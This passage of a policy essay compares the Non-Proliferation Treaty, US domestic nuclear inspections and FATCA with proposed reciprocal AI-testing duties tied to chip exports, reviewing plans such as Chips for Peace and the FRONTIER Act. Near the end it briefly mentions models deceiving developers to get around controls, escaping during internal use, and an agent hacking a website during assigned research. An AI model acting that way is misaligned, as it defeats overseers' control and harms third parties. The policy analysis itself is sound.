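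### An unequal treaty that nearly everyone joined

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, explicitly imposes unequal duties. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
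|---|---|---|
| **Weapons** | May not pass them to others (Article I) | May not make or acquire them (Article II) |
| **Inspections** | None required | Must accept them on all civilian nuclear material (Article III) |
| **Disarmament** | Must negotiate in good faith (Article VI) | Must negotiate in good faith (Article VI) |

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to make the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states temporary, but it sets no deadline, warhead limit or penalty. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a country to the UN Security Council for hiding nuclear material, while the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can delay disarmament for decades and face little more than complaints. The United States did, however, offer to open some of its civilian plants to inspectors.

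About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its unequal terms, which suggests that such terms don't reliably drive states away. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), an essay critical of nonproliferation efforts, remarks that the treaty's supporters like to stress its number of signatories. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. After 25 years, the treaty's members could have let it lapse, or renewed it for a fixed period to keep pressure on the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. They extended it indefinitely in 1995, which Scheinman (2021) counts among the decade's major successes. By then South Africa had dismantled the weapons it built in secret and joined as a non-nuclear state.

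But states had reasons to join that were unrelated to whether they approved of the terms. A country that gave up nuclear weapons wanted its neighbours to do the same, and many also wanted civilian nuclear technology or American protection. The membership figures therefore show that an unequal agreement can succeed if it offers enough in return.

During the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, India called for a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The final text did not provide one, and India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended them in an article called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. But India also had reason to fear China, which had beaten it in a border war in 1962 and tested its own bomb in 1964. In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through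 Disarmament Progress*, a 2013 policy brief for the Belfer Center, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf notes that Indian elites often cite the Chinese programme as a reason why India needed the bomb. Because India had both reasons to refuse, nobody can tell whether it would have signed an equal treaty.

A large enough customer can sometimes refuse a demand and get better terms later, as India did. It regained access to nuclear trade in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, exempted it from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear plants to inspection.

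A country can comply with an unequal agreement but refuse to strengthen it, as Brazil did. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors look for nuclear work a country has not declared. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy ruled out further treaty obligations until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. AI safety conditions would be especially vulnerable to this kind of refusal, because tests designed for one generation of models soon need replacing, and a resentful recipient could object to every revision.

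Iraq, Libya and North Korea all secretly pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their governments probably wanted the bomb for reasons that American disarmament would not have removed, so these cases provide little evidence about the effects of unfairness.

### Would American restraint have helped?

If unequal duties weaken the treaty, disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states should strengthen it. *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) sorts the arguments for and against this link into security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. For example, a government that fears an American attack has a security reason to want nuclear weapons. One that feels that a promise to it was broken may hold back in treaty negotiations, and one whose voters resent foreign inspectors may find it politically difficult to admit more.

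Knopf also separates direct links from indirect ones. A direct link exists when a nuclear-weapon state's behaviour leads another country to seek the bomb. An indirect link exists when a country with no wish for the bomb sees the five break their promise and stops helping to enforce the treaty. He considers the sense of unfairness the strongest reason to expect a link, since people who feel unfairly treated may refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would serve their interests. He concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament will tend to increase support for nonproliferation, but that the effect is likely to be small because so many other things affect governments' decisions. They could also have the opposite effect on an ally that relies on American protection and might want its own weapons if that protection weakened.

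Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the link statistically. He used the size of the American arsenal in each year from 1945 to 2011 and looked for a relationship with three kinds of behaviour by other states:

- exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons
- giving sensitive nuclear assistance to states without them
- voting on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council

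Kroenig found no evidence of a relationship with any of them, and the result held when he measured the American arsenal in other ways or used only parts of the data. He concludes that security, economic and political factors drive these decisions and that American nuclear posture explains little about them.

This is the best evidence against the critics' prediction, because it covers both a state's own weapons choices and its support for enforcement. But the study measures the size of the American stockpile, not whether the United States had bound itself. The stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 5,000 in 2011, but the United States never gave up its nuclear weapons, while from 1970 the treaty banned most of its members from having them. Comparing years with many warheads to years with fewer cannot show what would have happened if the United States had accepted the same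 ban.

Knopf raises a related objection in his brief, that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about whether the five recognized nuclear powers intend to keep them forever. These states would take more notice if the Senate ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests than if the Pentagon retired another thousand old warheads. He adds that other signs of commitment to disarmament might affect support for nonproliferation even if past cuts did not.

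A real effect of American conduct on whether states build nuclear weapons would also be hard to detect statistically, because only ten states have ever built them. Security Council votes offer more data, but they don't capture decisions like Brazil's to decline an optional agreement. Kroenig's findings still count heavily against the idea that modest American restraint leads to a visible, widespread increase in cooperation. If Washington required its own developers to run one more test, it should not expect Malaysia to change its laws in response.

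### When the accused answers back

Other governments can also answer an unequal demand by pointing to the United States' own conduct. Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin (2024) measured how whataboutism, or answering an accusation with the accuser's own misdeeds, affects American public opinion.

The survey ran in August and September 2021 with 2,452 American adults, who each read two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, it abused refugees in detention centres. The country accused was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. The United States criticised its government and promised to punish it. The accused government then declined to comment, denied the charge, or replied that the United States had done wrong too. In the election story, when the reply cited a similar American misdeed,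 it was funding candidates in foreign elections, either since 2000 or between 1946 and 1959. The unrelated misdeed was torturing terrorism suspects.

The table gives the change, in percentage points, compared with respondents who read that the accused had no comment.

| American misdeed in the reply | Approval of US conduct | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | −18 | −10 |
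| Older and similar | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated | −7 | No significant change |

It made little difference whether the reply came from Russia or Germany. Loss of credibility explained the largest share of the fall in approval, nearly 32%: respondents doubted that the criticism reflected a genuine American commitment. Doubts about whether the United States was the right country to police others explained about 12%. (These shares depend on assumptions about how the attitudes influence one another.)

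A second survey, of 3,200 adults in January 2022, tested replies from the American government. In the election story, no reply helped, whether the government dismissed the charge, claimed to have been promoting democracy, or said it had reviewed its policies. In the refugee story, citing America's wider record of helping refugees restored eight points of approval, and saying the government had investigated the complaints and improved conditions restored eleven.

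If Washington penalised Malaysia over an untested model, Malaysia could reply that American law required no such test. This would point to a recent American failing similar to Malaysia's own, the kind that did the most damage in the survey. US officials could cite voluntary testing in response. Similar replies worked in the survey when the issue was refugees, but respondents might see AI as a security matter, like the election story, where no reply worked.

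Chow and Levin questioned only Americans, so their results concern whether a president can keep domestic support for enforcing a demand, and only part of that support was lost. They don't show whether foreigners would comply. Chow lists as under review a further study, with Levin and Atsushi Tago, of how whataboutism affects third countries' views of American policy.

### What foreign publics do

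In *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, countries whose support Washington would have to win. The survey concerned alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine. Some people read that the International Criminal Court had made the accusation, some read that the United States had, and a control group read neither. The American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia was guilty and less willing to have their own governments impose sanctions. The court's accusation generally had a small positive effect, often too small to be statistically significant.

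The accusation also raised trust in the court and further lowered trust in the United States. A failed demand could therefore make people less willing to accept the next one. But Chaudoin and Lim did not vary American conduct. People may have distrusted the United States because of its wars, alliances or president, and a federal testing law would not address those reasons.

People can think less of the United States and still be willing to work with it. *Democratic backsliding damages favorable US image* describes three experiments with 11,810 respondents in twelve countries. News that American democracy was weakening lowered opinions of the United States, but an exploratory analysis found little evidence that it lowered support for cooperation.

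By contrast, *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) found that American trade barriers reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade. Parallel experiments gave the same result for cooperation on technology, and an experiment in Argentina supported the finding on trade. The effect came partly from a wish to retaliate against the United States.

The difference may be that a weakening American democracy mostly harms Americans, while a trade barrier is aimed at the respondents themselves. An unequal chip condition would be more like the trade barrier, because the burden would fall on people abroad, such as a Malaysian engineer who has to submit her model for testing when an American competitor does not. This explanation is tentative because the studies asked different people about different things.

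Some evidence suggests that people can still support a norm when the country promoting it violates it. *Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) reports two survey experiments in China that used news about racial discrimination in America. The news made respondents think worse of the United States and better of China, as Chinese state media would hope. But because it also drew attention to the norm against discrimination, respondents became more supportive of protecting minorities and more likely to say that China discriminated against its own.

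The same might happen if Chinese media attacked the United States for letting companies release untested models, since readers might start asking about Chinese models. But most people already condemned racial discrimination, while few hold firm views on testing frontier models. Gruffydd-Jones also distinguishes breaking a norm from openly disputing it. An American government that argues against binding safety duties is disputing the norm, and its example could lead others to conclude that the tests aren't needed.

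### Why a dominant state might still care

*Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (Finnemore, 2008) explains why even a state with no equal often fails to get its way. To use its power effectively, the state needs others to regard that power as legitimate, which gives them some control over it. If it builds institutions to win their acceptance, those institutions acquire rules that it can't easily escape. The state is then tempted to profess the rules but break them when they become inconvenient. Unrestrained hypocrisy undermines the legitimacy it was trying to build.

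Finnemore argues that judicious hypocrisy can help a dominant state reconcile its ideals with its interests, and that ideals it honours only in part can have lasting political effects. On this view, a president who urged every country to test its AI models while American law lagged behind might do some good, provided the gap was modest and other countries expected it to close.

Finnemore and Henry Farrell argue in a 2013 essay, excerpted in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, that American hypocrisy matters more than other countries' because most of the world lives within an order that the United States built. This suggests that a double standard on AI would do the most damage where Washington depends on other governments' help. It can refuse a chip licence alone, but it needs them to search warehouses, share evidence of smuggling and report accidents. They can do these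 things slowly without openly refusing.

Eisentraut (2024) warns in *Standard Deviation*, a brief for the Munich Security Conference, that some governments that accuse the West of hypocrisy have no interest in making it apply its principles more evenly. Binding rules for American frontier developers would do little to win those governments over.

### What chips can buy

The people in these surveys did not have to choose between a principle and access to processors. Nuclear history suggests that when a country faces such a choice, what it stands to lose can matter more than resentment. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a civilian nuclear programme makes a country less likely to build a bomb than its technical skills would suggest, because the programme attracts outside scrutiny and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. In 1976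 South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium, after Washington threatened its reactor financing and the alliance that protected it. Although the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads itself, South Korea yielded because it depended on American help.

Some historians think that pressure explains much of the nonproliferation record. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68* discusses newer studies that put nonproliferation at the centre of American Cold War strategy, along with an article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that treats the treaty system as collusion between the great powers. If they are right, the treaty's long list of members shows how much an unequal demand can achieve when the strongest states back it, even if others think it unfair.

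The United States has already used access to its chips to win concessions. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment while it was seeking American technology through a partnership with Microsoft. He describes proposals to use the same leverage to obtain safety measures, such as incident reports, a national AI safety institute and company commitments agreed by the G7. Washington has publicly asked for cuts in ties with Chinese firms but not for safety measures, and leverage may work less well for safety measures.

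A simple comparison explains why. Suppose *C* is the yearly cost to a company of complying honestly, *p* is the chance that Washington catches it if it cheats, and *L* is what it would lose if the chips stopped. A company that considers only money will comply if:

C < p × L

Suppose careful testing costs $20 million a year and losing the chips would cost $1 billion. The company will comply if its chance of being caught is above 2%. An inspector can see whether a data centre still contains Huawei equipment, so a company that breaks that condition is likely to be caught. The inspector would find it much harder to tell that a company asked its model only the easy questions about pathogens or never recorded an accident.

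Washington's control over chips lets it impose a large loss (*L*) on violators, but does much less to raise the chance of catching them (*p*). For that, Washington needs employees who come forward, local officials who investigate and other governments that share what they learn. They are also the most likely to be put off by a rule that exempts American companies. A double standard could therefore reduce honest testing without reducing the number of signatures.

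Using leverage also carries risks. Winter-Levy warns that if officials overestimate how scarce American technology is, they may lose the deal, the market and the partner. Negotiations can also be slow. Microsoft complained about waiting for licences even after G42 had reportedly made its changes, and Emirati sources said China used the delay to portray Washington as arrogant and unreliable. Country-by-country chip limits could become what one industry source called a "trustometer", a public ranking of how far Washington trusts each state. Opponents of strict controls fear that countries such as India and the Emirates would then drop their tentative cooperation on AI safety.

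Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the leverage the United States gets from export controls is shrinking. Smugglers get around the controls, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek built highly competitive models despite American restrictions. Countries can also benefit from smaller models that don't need the most advanced hardware.

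These points are stronger for some recipients than others. A government that wants AI for hospitals and schools can download a Chinese model and run it on modest hardware, so it has little reason to accept awkward terms. A company that hopes to train a frontier model still needs many advanced chips, and few have engineers as skilled as DeepSeek's. Washington therefore has the most leverage over the companies for which safety conditions matter most.

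In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht argues that a country can't really buy sovereignty by buying chips, because it still relies on others for models and the next generation of chips. Many governments want sovereignty anyway, and he names South Korea, Germany and France. He says that policymakers who studied the Emirati deal grew concerned about how far American involvement would restrict their use of the chips. Contract terms that forbid a switch to Chinese systems could drive such buyers away. Leicht is writing about commercial lock-in, but a safety condition that bound only foreigners would give these buyers another reason to look elsewhere.

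Buyers also have to judge whether Washington will keep its side of the deal. Chatham House describes American policy as inconsistent and mercurial. The administration scrapped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, while Congress pushed to tighten them. If Thailand passed a testing law in exchange for chips, it would meet its obligation at the start, but the next administration could still change the terms of sale. Such doubts may discourage recipients more than hypocrisy does, and a testing law for American developers would not remove them.

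### From warheads to chips

The nuclear record covers half a century of an actual agreement, and AI has no comparable record. There is no publicly known case in which the United States imposed a safety condition on a chip buyer and observers could then see whether the buyer tested its models properly. Washington never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and outsiders cannot check how any unpublished safety terms in the Emirati framework are working.

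The treaty also gave its members things that a chip licence would not. A state that renounced nuclear weapons gained directly if its neighbour did the same. Thailand has much less to gain from a cap on Malaysian training runs while the largest models come from California. Treaty members had a say in the text, and later in its extension, while the Commerce Department writes licence terms alone. The five nuclear-weapon states also promised in Article VI to negotiate disarmament, though they have kept that promise poorly. Washington has made no similar promise about testing its own developers. These differences suggest that a safety condition on chips would meet more resistance than the treaty did, at least from countries that can buy chips elsewhere.

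On the other hand, a chip buyer gives up far less than a country that renounces nuclear weapons. Testing a model takes time and money, but it may help the company find faults before its customers do. Buyers are also often businesses, which may care more about delivery dates than about whether their American rivals face the same rule, and surveys of the public can't measure how businesses weigh the two.

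The November 2026 rule exempts American companies in Malaysia, so it may provide the first real evidence of whether unequal demands fail, though only for security conditions. If Malaysian companies keep applying for licences and Malaysian officials keep helping to catch smugglers, unequal terms will have been more workable than critics expect. A rise in Chinese chip orders or a fall in joint investigations would support the critics.

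## Would reciprocal obligations answer the charge?

The most direct answer to a double standard is for the country that sets a rule to accept it too. If the United States wants Malaysia to make AI developers test their models, it can offer to make American developers do the same. This would be a reciprocal obligation, a duty that exporter and recipient both accept in the same or equivalent terms. The United States made comparable promises on nuclear inspections in 1967 and on bank data in the 2010s. Both times it delivered less than other countries had reason to expect, but they mostly accepted the arrangements.

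### Three forms of reciprocity

The charge that the United States has no right to make this demand rests on four premises: Washington demands safety duties abroad, it does not impose them at home, no relevant difference excuses this, and a party lacks standing to demand what it refuses to do itself. A reciprocal agreement can make any of the first three false, depending on how the two governments write it.

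Two countries take on identical duties when their laws use the same text. If American and Malaysian law both require every large developer to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, the United States is imposing at home what it demands abroad, and the second premise is false. But the same text will work in both countries only if they have similar agencies and laboratories. The United States lost the *US–Shrimp* case partly because it insisted that other governments copy its programme.

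Equivalent duties let each country reach the same result in its own way. A Malaysian developer might send its model to a foreign laboratory because Malaysia has none that can do the work, while an American developer uses one at home. A critic can still say that Washington does not impose exactly what it demands, but the third premise fails because the difference has a good reason. Equivalence is easy to abuse, though. American officials could claim that their voluntary testing agreements are equivalent to a Malaysian statute. A simple check is whether a developer that refused to test would break the law in both countries.

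In the last form, an agreement could delay Malaysia's testing duty until an American one is in force. Until then Washington has made an offer rather than a demand, so the first premise is false, and afterwards the second is false because American developers have the duty too. This protects Malaysia from taking on the duty alone. But if Congress never acts, Malaysian developers never have to test either, and a dangerous Malaysian model could be released untested while both governments wait.

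None of these forms answers the separate complaint about who makes the rules, unless Malaysia also helps to write the text.

### O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace"

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a pact among the United States, its democratic allies and most other states willing to accept the terms. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments.

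Each member of the pact would regulate frontier AI at home, holding systems developed or deployed on its territory to consistent standards aimed only at catastrophes. Models would be tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment. The pact would leave models without such capabilities to national law, and clear rules would determine whether and how developers could deploy the rest. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

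States that gain most from frontier AI would also have to share the benefits with other states, especially in the Global South, through computing capacity, local training, cash or cheaper access to models. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead in deciding what they get. He warns against handing over chips or model weights that a state could keep after breaking the agreement.

Finally, members would stop outsiders from undercutting them. They would protect model weights from theft and coordinate export controls on chips, and might extend those controls to cloud computing. A central organisation would publish standards for members to write into their own laws. Its experts and other members would check compliance, and a member that fell short could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

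This would require far more of the United States than a testing law would. Congress would have to regulate American developers and pay for benefit-sharing, and American regulators would have to let outsiders judge their work. Washington might also have to give up some control over its export policy, since O'Keefe expects allies to want procedures that restrain the more powerful members. That would partly answer the Chinese complaint about who makes the rules, at least for countries inside the pact. But the Trump administration told the Security Council that it "totally rejects" something close to this.

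Expulsion is the weak point of the plan. Factories in Taiwan make 90% of advanced AI chips, according to O'Keefe, so allies could in theory punish the United States by stopping deliveries. But Taiwan depends on American help against China, so it would be very unlikely to try. Members would therefore differ in their power to enforce the duties they share. O'Keefe himself worries that governments will be too lenient with their national champions, and says the plan probably works best where members can trust each other to regulate in good faith.

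### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes making access to chips depend more directly on regulation. He expects the plan's several layers to take years or decades to build.

Governments would first tighten their own rules. A developer that now only notifies officials of a large training run might later have to submit a risk assessment and eventually get approval before starting. Regulators could also audit large data centres and decide, after independent tests, whether a developer may release a high-risk model.

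An International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common standards and monitor compliance. It would also promote access to AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear power. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely start with American allies than include China from the beginning.

The penalty would come from the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members could not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country whose regulation the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without approved safeguards. A country that failed could improve its rules and apply again. Because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive, a country could not stock up once and then ignore the agency. Belfield estimates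 that the restriction would cover less than 1% of high-end chips.

The United States would have to meet the standard it sets for others. In 2024 Belfield could treat the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 as a start, but since the order's repeal there has been no general federal regime for an agency to certify. American companies design most advanced AI chips but import them from Taiwanese factories, so if members applied the agreement literally, an uncertified United States could not lawfully receive those chips. No American government would sign such an agreement unless it was confident of certification, so the plan depends on Congress acting first.

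Belfield concedes that critics could attack the agreement, like the nuclear treaty, for dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. He says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, large importers without effective regulation, might resent losing access to chips. The nuclear treaty is harsher in one respect, because no other country can join its five nuclear-weapon states, while any country could earn certification for chips.

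But Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies might eventually carry out frontier training in a joint public-private project, which could bring the division back. A country outside that group could meet every standard and import chips, and still have no part in training the most capable models.

### Nuclear inspections in the United States

President Johnson faced a similar complaint in the 1960s. The proposed Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would open other countries' civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors but exempt American ones. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would raise their costs and expose commercial secrets, while their American competitors would not be inspected.

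On 2 December 1967 President Johnson declared that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He promised that once safeguards applied under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency could apply them to all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. President Carter later explained that Johnson wanted to show that inspections would put no nation at a commercial disadvantage (American Presidency Project).

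The promise took thirteen years to carry out. The United States and the agency signed an agreement in 1977, and it entered into force in 1980, after the Senate approved it. The agreement did not require the agency to inspect every eligible site. According to White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, the United States supplies a list of these sites, and the agency can either ask a site only for reports or apply full safeguards, including inspections.

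According to *IAEA Safeguards*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian nuclear plants, the list holds close to 300 sites, and the IAEA has selected about 20 for inspection since 1980. Inspectors have visited those sites more than 700 times. The NRC counts only one site still under inspection, a storage vault at the Savannah River nuclear complex in South Carolina. The vault holds plutonium left over from the weapons programme, so inspections there do little to put American power companies on an equal footing with German or Japanese ones. Washington can also remove sites from the list as it sees fit.

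Carnegie Endowment (2013) concludes that "political and economic realities" compromised Johnson's aims of universality and equity. Inspectors look for civilian material diverted to weapons, and a country that openly keeps thousands of warheads has little reason to divert any. An agency with a limited budget will usually learn more by inspecting elsewhere.

Even so, the offer probably helped the treaty. DTIRP, a United States Defense Department programme that prepares sites for arms-control inspections, calls the American offer and a similar British one "instrumental" in getting the major industrialised states without nuclear weapons to accept the treaty. DTIRP is not a neutral judge of American diplomacy, but those states' actions also suggest that the offers mattered. During negotiations over the details in 1970 and 1971, Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed a plan that would have concentrated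 inspections on American and British plants that were advanced in design or commercially sensitive. They evidently cared about the plants that competed with theirs. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, before Washington had signed the inspection agreement.

The offer of reciprocal inspections of power stations did not win over India, which objected that five countries could keep nuclear weapons. A reciprocal testing law for AI would likewise answer only some objections. It could reassure a Malaysian company that worries about the cost of tests its American competitors avoid, but it would not satisfy a government that objects to American control of the chip supply. An exemption for models with national security uses would also leave out some of the models that other countries fear most.

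### Bank data under FATCA

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, is a closer parallel to a condition on chips, because Washington again used access to something others needed as leverage. The law required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans to the US tax authorities. A bank that refused would lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends, which few international banks could afford.

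Privacy laws in many countries prevented banks from sending the data, so the US Treasury negotiated agreements with their governments. Under the most common kind, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to Washington. In the reciprocal version, the United States sends some data back. It also acknowledges the need for "equivalent levels of reciprocal automatic information exchange" and commits to pursue regulations and support legislation to achieve them.

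The exchange in the reciprocal agreements is unequal from the start:

| Account | What the partner government receives or sends |
|---|---|
| An American's savings account in Paris | France sends the balance and the interest |
| A French resident's savings account in Miami | The United States sends the interest but not the balance |
| A Paris account of a shell company that an American controls | France identifies the American |
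| A Miami savings account of a shell company that a French resident controls | The United States sends nothing about the French owner |

The executive branch did what it could under existing law. In 2012 the Treasury issued regulations requiring American banks to report interest paid to residents of other countries. Equal exchange needed legislation. The Obama administration repeatedly asked Congress to make banks report balances and other missing information, but Congress did not pass the legislation.

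Other governments meanwhile adopted the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published in 2014. More than 100 jurisdictions, including China, now exchange account data under it. The United States has not joined and relies on its own agreements. In 2018 the European Parliament complained that the US agreements with EU countries lacked reciprocity, but those countries kept sending data.

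FATCA therefore supports both sides of the argument over whether unequal demands work. Washington got what it wanted with an unequal demand because the 30% penalty did not depend on anyone's goodwill. The promise of reciprocity made the agreements easier for partner governments to defend at home, even though the inequality lasted. But a careless safety test is harder to spot than a missing bank balance, so resentment might do Washington more harm over AI.

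The wording of the promise matters too. Under FATCA, the United States committed itself only to seek equal exchange, so it can say it kept its promise without delivering equal exchange. A Malaysian negotiator should therefore not accept an American promise to "support relevant legislation" on model testing in return for a Malaysian statute.

### A model clause

A reciprocal safety clause could be short:

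> Any developer in either country that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must test it for dangerous capabilities before release, and must report any serious safety incident to its government within 72 hours of learning of it.

The two governments would need an annex defining dangerous capabilities and serious incidents, and would have to decide who runs the tests. The table shows what would change if the United States and Malaysia both wrote the clause into law.

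| | United States | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | A federal duty replaces voluntary agreements | A new duty, probably with outside technical help at first |
| **Incident reports** | A federal deadline of 72 hours, against 15 days for most incidents in California | A new duty, and a new office to receive the reports |
| **Developers affected at once** | The leading American laboratories | Probably none |

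The last row follows from the threshold of 10^26 operations. A Malaysian company with 5,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, would perform about 2 × 10^18 operations a second and need roughly 580 days to reach the threshold. Until a Malaysian developer had several times as many chips, or much newer ones, the clause would mostly bind American developers.

So in its early years this clause would reverse the usual complaint, because the United States would have to regulate an industry it has so far left largely to itself, while Malaysia would accept a rule that placed no burden on its companies. Washington might still want the deal, because Malaysia's duty would already be in place if someone built a much larger data centre there. American companies also could not escape the rule by training their models in Malaysia.

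If Australia had been the partner country, the reporting half of the clause would have required OpenAI to report its breach of the Australian Medicare portal by 15 August 2026 at the latest. That is 72 hours after OpenAI recorded the breach internally and almost four weeks before it told Australia. But the report would have gone to the developer's own government, in this case the US government, which the clause doesn't oblige to tell Australia. The clause needs another sentence requiring each government to promptly pass on any report of harm in the other country.

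The testing half also has a gap, because a test before release would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The two countries could close the gap by requiring the test before a developer uses a model extensively internally.

### What a president can promise

A president can sign an agreement containing this clause, but the signature alone would not oblige any American company to test a model. A similar problem arose in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an International Court of Justice ruling on Mexican prisoners in the United States. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling created an international obligation, but held that the president could not make it binding domestic law without Congress.

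A president could instead submit the clause to the Senate as a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 seats in the new Senate, so even a united party would need 11 Republicans. Penalties for companies would probably still require an ordinary law. Passing an ordinary law is therefore more practical, and Congress could do so before the agreement.

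Sometimes an older statute already gives the president enough power. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for its reporting duties, though requiring developers to carry out tests would require a broader reading of that statute. The next president can also revoke such an order, as Trump did. If Malaysia had passed a matching law in early 2024, only Malaysia would still have had such rules a year later.

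A later government can undo a statute too, though it needs Congress to do so, or it can leave the statute in place and stop enforcing it. The agreement could guard against both by letting either country suspend its own duty if the other repeals its law or stops enforcing it. Malaysia would then not have to keep a law that the United States had dropped. But one country's failure could end testing in both, even though the risks from untested models would remain.

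Suspension would also not restore Malaysia's chip supply if Washington cut it off. A careful recipient would ask for licences that stay valid for a fixed period, perhaps the three to five years before AI chips need replacing. That would limit the damage from a change of president, but it would also reduce Washington's leverage if Malaysia cheated, so the two governments would bargain hard over the length of the period.

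### Equal text and unequal burdens

The same rule can take a much larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one. If testing costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for an American developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for a Malaysian start-up with revenue of $100 million. The start-up could reasonably suspect that the American developer welcomed the rule because it discouraged competition.

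The burden on governments is unequal too. Washington already has technical staff who test frontier models, while Malaysia might have to recruit a team from a small pool of specialists to supervise companies that do not yet exist. This inequality is the strongest reason to prefer equivalent duties to identical ones. Malaysia could accept test results from a competent foreign laboratory and set up its own office later. The richer country could also pay for part of the testing, as O'Keefe's idea of benefit-sharing suggests.

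A country that accepts its own rule is not hypocritical merely because it can better afford to comply. But these costs do affect whether the terms are fair and whether Malaysia will carry them out properly. A start-up that spends a fifth of its revenue on tests, for example, has a strong motive to run cheap ones.

The threshold can also shift the burden to other countries over time. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation, a fixed line at 10^26 operations will miss some of them. Lowering the line would bring in smaller companies, and more of those may be outside the United States. The countries bound by the rule should therefore have to agree on any change. Otherwise, the United States could write a rule that applied mainly to its own developers at first and later mainly to foreign ones.

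### The FRONTIER Act as the American half

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), already before Congress, could supply much of what the clause requires. The table compares the clause with the bill as introduced.

| The model clause | The FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Applies above 10^26 training operations | Uses the same threshold, which officials may raise but not lower |
| Requires tests before release | Requires large developers to assess each model; other frontier developers need only publish the assessments they make |
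| Requires incident reports within 72 hours | Sets the same deadline, and 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Needs a penalty to be binding | Allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Should pass reports to the other country | Sends reports to federal officials and to states that ask for them |

Incident reporting is the closest match. The 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred. The definition covers loss of control of a model, theft of its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The model need not have been released, so an escape during internal use could count. A court might still have to decide whether an agent that hacks a website while doing its assigned research is out of control.

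The testing duty is less direct. A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses whether each model has a capability that could cause a catastrophe. Commerce Department officials would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which would make the duty firmer than California's. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, including for models they use only internally.

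A developer counts as "large" only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Training a model above 10^26 operations can cost much less. The run described earlier, 100 days on 29,000 H100s, would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A new American company could train such a model for that amount and release it without running any test under the Act, while a Malaysian company of the same size would have to test under the clause. To make the duties match, Congress could extend the assessment requirement to every frontier developer, or the two countries could limit the clause to large developers.

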